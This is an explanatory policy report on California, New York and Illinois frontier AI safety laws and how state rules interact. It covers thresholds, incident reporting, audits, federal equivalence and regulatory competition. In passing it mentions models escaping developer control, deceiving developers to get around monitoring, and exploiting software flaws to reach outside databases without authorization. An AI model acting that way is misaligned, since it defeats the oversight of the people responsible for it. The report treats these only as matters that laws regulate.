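# Subnational AI safety laws: how joining them up can weaken or strengthen oversight

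## Why separate state AI laws might weaken oversight

In 2025, California and New York enacted safety laws for the developers of the most capable AI models, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Congress has passed no comparable law, although it had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

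A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model once, at great expense, and sells access to it over the internet in all fifty states. A requirement in one state can therefore change a product that people use in the other forty-nine, and a danger that one state's officials miss can harm people in every state. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about how state laws should fit together and whether doing so would strengthen or weaken oversight.

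### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers want a threshold that companies can check in advance, so the three states set it at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, by the think tank Third Way, compares this measure to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The count measures the amount of computation, which lawmakers use as a proxy for what the model can do. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

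A patchwork is a set of laws on the same subject that differ from state to state. For example, some states let drivers hold a phone during a call, while a neighboring state may fine them for it.

States can join such laws up in several ways. Harmonization makes the rules the same or nearly the same, just as a red light means stop in every state. Under mutual recognition, the rules stay different, but each state accepts what another has approved. For example, an Ohio driver can drive in Texas on an Ohio license without taking the Texas test. An interstate compact is a contract between states that each of them enacts as law. It can create a joint agency, such as the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which collects the tolls on the George Washington Bridge.

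Congress can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves states free to require more. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but employers in states with a higher minimum must pay the higher rate. Ceiling preemption forbids states to require anything more than the federal rule or different from it, which is why a cereal box carries the same nutrition panel in every state. A moratorium bans state laws for a period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them.

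Under a federal floor, state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would give way, but someone has to decide which laws protect people more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this difficulty. For example, if a state law demands faster incident reports than the federal one but applies to fewer companies, it is not obvious that it protects people more.

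### What people object to in a patchwork

The word "patchwork" is used for at least three different complaints about state AI laws, and fixing one can make another worse. The complaints are that conflicting duties cost firms money, that gaps let a developer escape the stricter law, and that harmonization results in the weakest version.

Industry groups and the White House emphasize the cost of complying with separate state laws. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025), a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned a House subcommittee of dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision", and said that small companies struggle most with the paperwork. President Trump similarly argued in a December 2025 executive order that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups"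 (quoted in the institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*).

Some Democrats also see a patchwork of state laws as a problem. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors on the issue, including Kathy Hochul of New York and Ned Lamont of Connecticut. But Hochul still signed New York's frontier law three months later, and Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026.

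The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is mainly a forecast of growth and does not measure what compliance costs a developer. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures cover AI legislation of every kind, while only three states have a safety law for frontier developers.

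The cost argument looks weak for those laws in particular. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, calls the expense "a rounding error" for frontier firms. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so they do not fall on the kind of start-up that Trump's executive order describes. Weinberg also says there is no systematic evidence that state AI laws slow innovation, but this is less persuasive because the laws are too new for such evidence to have built up either way.

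The effect of separate laws also depends on whether their duties conflict or merely differ. If one state requires an incident report within three days and another within fifteen, a company that reports within three has obeyed both. Duties conflict only when obeying one law means breaking another, as would happen if one state ordered a company to publish a test result and another ordered it to keep the result secret. Where duties merely differ, a company can build a product that meets the strictest version and sell it everywhere. Thierer objects that one or two large states would then dictate policy for the whole country. A safety advocate could see the same mechanism as the biggest advantage of separate state laws.

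The complaint about gaps comes more often from state officials and legislators, who have to decide whom a law should cover. A developer might avoid a strict law by choosing its location if the law applies according to the company's address, or if states agree to accept one another's approvals. It could then seek approval in the most lenient state and sell in the strictest, a practice known as jurisdiction hopping. Where the law applies to sales within the state, moving the head office does not avoid it, because the developer still wants customers there.

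A dangerous model can also fall outside a law's definition if it needs less computing power than the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier California bill in 2024, warning that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". His veto message appears in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Drafters in New York and Michigan later tried to include cheaper models, apparently with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind, but New York's legislators eventually dropped the attempt. But this kind of gap has little to do with laws being separate. If fifty states passed identical laws with the same threshold, the same model would be exempt everywhere, whereas at least one of fifty different laws might cover it. Weinberg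 defends the patchwork partly on the grounds that independent bodies have independent ideas and together address problems that a single regulator would miss.

Safety advocates worry more about what happens when the laws become alike. Harmonization requires agreement, and states tend to agree on the duties that few people object to. CSIS found that state bills lost their most controversial provisions and grew more alike on the way to becoming law. It describes the measures with the widest support as "the minimum common denominator", and suggests that California's mild final text had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. Illinois was an exception, keeping a requirement for outside evaluation that California and New York had both dropped.

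A weak common rule does the most damage when it also prevents states from setting stricter ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly argued that a draft federal bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was weaker than a bill already in Congress, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law as a state legislator, also criticized the draft. There is still a reasonable case for starting with limited rules. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to begin with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Much then depends on whether legislators remain free to strengthen the rules later.

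People who complain of a patchwork do not all want the same thing. A federal ceiling would relieve companies of the cost of differing state laws and fix oversight at whatever level Congress chose. A federal floor would stop any state from falling below the minimum, but companies would still face stricter rules in some places. Broadband Breakfast describes the industry's difficulty as whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now.

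### Measuring whether oversight rises or falls

Three measures are enough here to tell strong oversight from weak. The level of a duty is how much it requires of a developer. Publishing a safety plan, for example, is a lower level than submitting to an outside test. Coverage is which developers and models the duty applies to. Enforcement is whether anyone checks compliance, and what happens to a company that fails to comply.

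A law can impose strict duties but cover few companies. Using public estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, CSIS found that, as of May 2026, only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. These estimates come from outsiders and may miss models, but if they are roughly right, a duty with that threshold would not apply to most of the industry.

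An AI safety law can leave a company's conduct unchanged if it is not enforced. When a developer publishes a safety plan, the public has little more than the company's word unless someone independent can check whether staff follow the plan and the company faces a penalty for a false account. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models took "trust but verify" as its motto in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In one rating that CSIS cites, the best company scored only 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. Good conduct is also fragile when it is voluntary. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding security flaws, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. Six developers made a voluntary agreement with the White House in December 2026 to hire external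 safety auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Government checkers may also lack independence. Officials at the federal government's AI testing center, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

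These measures can distinguish the three likely outcomes. In a race to the bottom, states lower their standards or keep them low to attract or retain firms. In an upward ratchet, each new law matches or exceeds the last, and standards seldom fall. In a stalemate, too many parties can block a common rule, so nobody agrees on one or updates the one that exists.

| Outcome | Level | Coverage | Enforcement |
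|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | States repeal duties, or pass weaker ones than their neighbors | Thresholds rise and exemptions multiply | Agencies go easy on firms that might leave |
| Upward ratchet | Later laws keep the earlier duties and add to them | Definitions widen to take in models that earlier laws missed | Agencies gain inspectors and powers, and use them |
| Stalemate | Duties stay as they were while models change | An old threshold misses new kinds of model | No agency gets the power or the money to act |

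A state that lowers its standards is not necessarily competing with other states. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the change removed important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reported. But xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, so their pressure may explain the weaker standards better than rivalry with other states does.

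Vetoes are more relevant evidence of a race to the bottom. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several wide-ranging AI bills because they thought the bills were too onerous for the industry's development. That fits a race to the bottom if the governors feared losing firms to a neighboring state. It fits equally well if they thought the bills were badly made and would have vetoed them even if firms had no other state to move to. A company's threat to leave followed by a concession, or a state advertising its lighter rules, would be better evidence.

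A ratchet of ever stricter statutes is also easy to misread, because oversight grows mostly on paper if no agency ever opens an investigation. Lawmaking can also stall in one place while it advances in another. Levy found that by June 2026, Congress had stalled on AI while the states were moving ahead with narrower bills than those their governors had rejected.

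## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three state laws on frontier models require much the same things. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it manages the worst risks, follow that document, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws lets an official block a model's release because the model is dangerous.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amending bill, S.8828, in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a "core regulatory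 template" common to all three laws, and much of their wording is identical.

### The shared duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition. It does not cover a chatbot that harms one child or a hiring tool that discriminates, which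 are left to other laws.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. In all three states, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

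The company must then follow its own framework. If the company has promised outside testing before each release, for example, skipping the tests breaks the law. But it may weaken the framework, or delete that promise entirely, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only provide basic information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

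Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. The California Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but added that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. For a company that already has a good plan, the law mostly adds a penalty for ignoring it.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
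|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research by the state's colleges is exempt | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
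| Risk assessment | Summary with each new model; summary of internal-use risks every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Similar to California, with published summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
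| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No clause | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
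| Enforcing body | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; reports also go to the state's emergency management agency |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit on January 1, 2028 |
| Local rules | Displaces those adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | No clause | Reserves regulation of frontier models to the state |

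Published comparisons differ from the statutes on some of these points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the start of SB 53, and the act contains no delayed start. CSIS gives January 2027, but the act's 2027 dates are for the first annual reports by state agencies. The enrolled Illinois bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, while CSIS lists 15 days.

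Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties in the Illinois act, including the audit, start a year after the rest. The duty to have a safety framework also starts a year late. So in 2027 a large developer will have to register with Illinois, publish transparency reports and report incidents there, but the legal duty to follow its safety framework will come from California and New York.

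California and Illinois also restrict their cities from making their own AI rules, although neither state wants Congress to restrict states in the same way. San Francisco, where several AI companies have their offices, cannot pass a stricter rule on catastrophic risks from frontier developers. The Illinois clause is broader because it blocks any local regulation of frontier models, whether or not it concerns catastrophes.

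### What companies have to report

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. This is the clearest difference in strictness between California and the other two states. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its internal investigation to finish.

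Very few events qualify as a "critical safety incident" under these laws. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other qualifying events are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

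*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, mentions models that have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under the three definitions, a developer would not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived the developer. It also would not have to report that a thief had copied an entire frontier model but not yet used it. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Shortening the reporting deadline would not achieve that unless the definition also changed.

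Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. California's Labor Code chapter has almost the same provisions as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal reporting among the Illinois law's distinctive features. California also lets an employee sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge for an immediate order against the company. The New York act has no whistleblower clause, so staff there must rely on general employment law.

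### What lawmakers dropped and what came back

The California and New York laws are both scaled-back versions of earlier bills. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on operators of computing clusters, who would have had to verify their customers' identities. CSIS reports that the shutdown provision was among the most controversial and went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the European Union's AI Act. It also reports that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the provision.

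After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom convened the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and the bills then before New York and Michigan had also dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to include a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the duty before the final vote.

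New York's bill also shrank. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. CSIS found that an early version also required audits and protected whistleblowers, and that the audit requirement met fierce opposition. The amended act has none of these provisions. On audits, it requires only that a company describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they took part in assessing a model, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

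Not every change weakened the duties. Earlier US bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths. SB 53's final text lowered it to 50 deaths or serious injuries, and New York and Illinois then adopted the lower threshold. SB 53 also added loss of control over a model to the definition. California's law omits SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but New York's keeps it, and the Illinois version differs only slightly from New York's.

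New York's amendment weakened the duties but also improved enforcement. MLex reported that S.8828 added reporting and registration requirements and created the new office. That office may write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require companies to submit what they learned after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to add any new duties there.

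Illinois brought back the audit requirement. Dunne (2026) points out in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction has one. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency duties, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and developers must give them access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

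The auditor's report must cover the quality of the company's internal controls and any material departures from the requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

This is a compliance audit, so it can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company that promised poor tests can still pass. It is also unclear how much of the report the state will see. The Illinois act gives the emergency agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions", but it also exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected them to hold some. Officials who have only the redacted version may struggle to tell whether a redaction is justified or merely convenient for the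 company.

California legislators passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but a mandatory outside check on frontier developers was still only a proposal two months later. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that on November 18 the governor proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and an emergency power for the state to shut AI down. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, whose shutdown provision dealt with a developer's ability to switch off its own model rather than a state power to do so. California has the weakest reporting deadline of the three states, but it would have the strongest powers if the legislature adopts the proposal.

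### How much the 10^26 threshold leaves out

In all three laws, the 10^26-operation threshold covers the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes afterwards. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by excluding those later stages from its count.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

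If Kaplan counted operations as the statutes do, most of the 2026 Claude models are not legally frontier models. Anthropic probably still qualifies as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" suggests that at least one exists. But nearly all the duties concern only frontier models. The framework has to cover the company's frontier models, the transparency report is due when it releases one, and the quarterly summaries concern their internal use. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only risk from frontier models.

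The threshold also limits incident reporting. The California and Illinois laws say developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below it. The Illinois audit would miss these models too, because it checks compliance with duties that do not apply to them.

California's whistleblower chapter is the main exception. It defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, a term with no computing threshold. A safety employee at Anthropic who thought a smaller Claude model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore be protected for reporting it. The same employee could not rely on the equivalent Illinois clause, because Illinois uses the frontier-model definition throughout. California's protection also does not cover staff at a company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, because that company is not a frontier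 developer.

A company can voluntarily apply its framework to all its models, but it is doubtful that an attorney general could enforce such a promise, because the statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks and define those risks as coming from frontier models. Much of the oversight of some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore depend on the voluntary commitments that the laws were meant to strengthen.

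The legislature foresaw part of this problem, warning in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. The findings do not mention the possibility that a leading company's best models would need less computing power than the threshold.

Outsiders also have no reliable way to check whether a model crosses the computing threshold. None of the three acts requires a developer to publish the computing power used in training, although the New York and Illinois registration forms could ask for it, since both states let the agency decide what the form must contain. For now the public relies on estimates like those from Epoch AI, and Kaplan's remark suggests that these tend to be too high for at least one company.

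The European Union's heaviest duties apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. CSIS reports that Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 put about fifteen models between the two thresholds, so on those figures the European rules cover about eighteen models and the state laws three. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing a systemic risk, so it can cover an efficient model without new legislation.

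A threshold of 10^25 in the United States would cover many of the missing models now, but it would become outdated in the same way if algorithms keep improving. It would also cover weaker models along with the strong ones. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the tradeoff between burdening relatively benign models with a broad definition and missing dangerous ones with a narrow definition. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws reduces the burden of a broad definition, since a small company with a weak model would face only the lighter duties. A lower threshold would therefore burden such companies less under the state laws than under a law without a revenue test.

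An earlier draft of SB 53 included a weak version of the EU's designation power, under which the Attorney General could propose to the legislature how to manage the risks from smaller developers. The final act instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes. The department has to keep the definition tied to the actual frontier, but it also has to consider whether companies can tell before training begins if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria conflict. A threshold based on computing power lets companies tell in advance if they are covered. A test of what a model can do would follow the frontier much more closely, but nobody can run it until the model exists. The department can only recommend changes, so making one would require another act.

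### Accepting a federal standard

The three laws also contain equivalence clauses, which let a developer satisfy some state duties by following a federal standard. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the procedure common to all three in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. A state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. After that, the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets that standard.

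In California and New York the clause covers only incident reporting. The federal standard must require reports that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that used the federal standard would still have to meet each state's other requirements, including those for the framework and the transparency reports.

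Illinois sets more conditions for the federal standard but gives developers broader relief if the standard meets them. The standard must require equivalent incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's act, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The developer can then count as complying with the whole act. A federal law that copied SB 53 word for word would fail the Illinois test because SB 53 has no audit requirement. The clause gives Congress or a federal agency a modest reason to include audits if it wants companies to have a single set of rules, although Congress could instead override the state law.

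Under all three laws, a company that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. Suppose a federal agency required incident reports within 48 hours and California recognized that standard. A developer that had signed up for the federal route would break California law by reporting on the tenth day, even though SB 53 gives other developers 15 days. The state could also enforce a federal guidance document that was voluntary at the federal level, because the company had agreed to be bound by it.

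New York requires a developer that takes the federal route to send the state copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. California and Illinois accept a federal standard even if it doesn't require any reports to the state, so they could have to rely on a federal agency to tell them about an incident at a company in their own state.

Morrison Foerster expects the clauses to help the state laws survive challenges in court. When Congress passes a law without saying whether it overrides state law, judges sometimes infer that it does because the two conflict. A state law that already accommodates the federal rule is harder to challenge on that ground. The clauses would not protect the state laws from a federal law that expressly overrode them.

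The states offer to accept federal standards, but none of them accepts another state's. Although New York and Illinois define an incident in nearly the same way and set the same deadline, a developer will still have to report separately to each. This puts little burden on a company, and it helps oversight because an incident that one agency overlooks will reach another. It also prevents a company from picking the most lenient state, which a clause recognizing other states' laws could allow.

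Sharing the reports between states would be separate from accepting one another's rules. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) argues that states could share them securely through a platform financial regulators already use. New York's act helps because it lets the new office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The California and Illinois acts mention the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that may not cover agencies in other states.

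### Who enforces the laws, and with what money

Only each state's attorney general can seek the main civil penalties. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit has its own costs, but the fines alone are unlikely to matter much to a company of this size.

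Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three acts, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the act itself would provide no fine.

In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency management agencies, which prepare for disasters, while in New York they go to an office inside the regulator of banks and insurers. None of the three acts sets a budget or a number of staff. New York and Illinois charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running the law, so if only a few companies meet the definition, they will pay the whole cost. SB 53 has no such fee, so its administration has to compete with other state spending for funds. California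 does seem to be acquiring some expertise. According to Ziosi, Michael Chen, who is one of the report's writers, has moved from the University of Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services.

None of the three acts gives the receiving agency power to enter a company's offices or test a model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group's objection applies equally to New York unless its office uses its rule-making power. It applies less to Illinois, where from 2028 an auditor will at least look at the documents behind a company's public claims.

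There is little enforcement to assess so far. Of the three laws, only California's was in force in 2026. In November, Ziosi was still discussing choices "at the beginning of implementation", such as which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. These reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will first learn about them from anonymized annual totals. California must start producing these totals in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois in January 2029.

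## When competition between states lowers standards, raises them or blocks agreement

A developer can escape a state's law by moving if the law applies to companies based there, but not if it applies to companies that sell there. Which type of law states choose has a large effect on whether competition between them lowers or raises standards.

Under a home-state rule, a firm must follow the law of the jurisdiction that licenses it or where it is based, even when it sells elsewhere. Under a host-state rule, it must follow the law of every jurisdiction where it sells. Economists and lawyers have debated the effects of both rules for decades, mostly for local taxes, company charters and pollution.

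### A model with three states

Suppose a developer can sell one AI model in three states. In this example, with invented numbers, it would earn $400 million a year before compliance costs in State A, $200 million in State B and $20 million in State C. Meeting a strict safety law costs $30 million a year and meeting a light one costs $5 million, however many states the developer sells in. The developer cannot make a separate version for each state, and a model that meets the strict law also meets the light one.

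| Arrangement | Profit from selling in all three states | Profit from leaving the strict state | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state rule, only State A is strict | $620m − $30m = $590m | $220m − $5m = $215m | Meets the strict law everywhere |
| Host-state rule, only State C is strict | $620m − $30m = $590m | $600m − $5m = $595m | Leaves State C |
| Mutual recognition, only State A is strict | $620m − $5m = $615m | No reason to leave | Gets a license in B or C and meets the light law everywhere |

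If only State A is strict, people in B and C are also protected by its law, even though their own legislatures never passed it. If only State C is strict, its residents lose the product and everyone else gets the light version. The strict law costs the developer an extra $25 million, so it complies only if it earns more than that from the strict states combined.

More generally, the developer chooses the set of states K that gives it the most profit:

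profit(K) = revenue from the states in K − cost of meeting the strictest law in K

Under a host-state rule, the developer therefore meets the highest standard among the markets worth keeping. Small states can change the result by acting together. If a fourth state with a $20 million market copied State C's law, the two markets would together be worth $40 million and the developer would comply.

Mutual recognition lowers the effective standard from the strictest state's to the most lenient state's. State A keeps its strict law but must accept a license from B or C, so the developer gets one there. Even if B were strict too, the developer could get its license from State C, which has about 3 percent of the revenue but would then set the standard for the whole market. A home-state rule has the same effect if the developer can move its base cheaply.

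The developer might also be able to make two versions. It has no reason to if strictness only adds a fixed cost, because it must pay that cost anyway to stay in State A. But suppose the strict version is less attractive and would lose $50 million of sales in B and C, while a second version would cost $10 million to maintain. Selling the strict version everywhere would bring in $540 million, compared with $575 million from selling it only in A and the light version elsewhere. Only State A would then keep the protection that all three states had shared.

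### The case that competition improves standards

The model shows which standard a firm will meet, but not whether that standard is good. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, gave an influential reason to think that competition between governments serves people well. Other economists had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public goods, because each person gains by understating their wishes and letting others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal their wishes by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends heavily on them, while a golfer picks a town with a municipal course.

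Tiebout's argument works only under demanding assumptions. People must move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and not need a job nearby. One community's services must also neither help nor harm its neighbors. Tiebout wrote that the argument applies to state governments too, but "with less force".

Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (1988) built a similar model for firms. Revesz (1997) uses it in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* to argue against the race-to-the-bottom theory. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. Attracting more capital raises wages but means accepting less tax revenue or dirtier air. In the model, competition pushes the tax down until it just covers the services that firms use, such as police and fire protection. Each jurisdiction then tightens its standard until the next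 unit of clean air would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them, which is also the best standard for society as a whole.

The older view treats states as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two states would both rather be strict together than lax together, but each can attract firms by being lax alone, so both end up lax. Revesz accepts that this can happen, but argues that competition can equally make standards too strict. A firm with market power can extract a lax standard from a state, and a state with market power can impose an overly strict one on a firm. A federal minimum would help in the first case, and a federal maximum in the second.

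Revesz also argues that federal rules on pollution would not end the competition, because states that could no longer offer lax environmental standards would offer lower taxes or weaken other protections instead. His critic Daniel Esty thinks that would still be an improvement, because environmental damage is unusually hard to see and sometimes irreversible. Revesz answers that irreversible damage is a reason for more caution at every level of government, but doesn't determine which level should regulate.

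Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, tested the theory by surveying state regulators. Nearly a third said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict, and somewhat fewer said it had done so because another state's was stricter. A substantial minority of states had relaxed standards to attract industry. Yet other studies found that environmental standards have little effect on where firms locate. Engel concluded that states were giving up environmental quality and getting almost nothing in return.

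Revesz objected that a small influence on location is not zero, and that the survey did not cover firms expanding existing plants. He also argued that it could not show whether the original standards were too strict, in which case relaxing them would have been an improvement. This last objection also applies to AI, since a state that repeals a useless reporting duty to please a developer lowers its standards without making anyone less safe. Still, Engel's survey shows that regulators react to rival states, sometimes by tightening their rules.

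### Company charters in Delaware

American company law is a long-running test of the home-state rule. A company can get its charter in any state, and that state's law governs disputes between its directors and shareholders wherever it does business. Delaware has attracted far more out-of-state companies than any other state.

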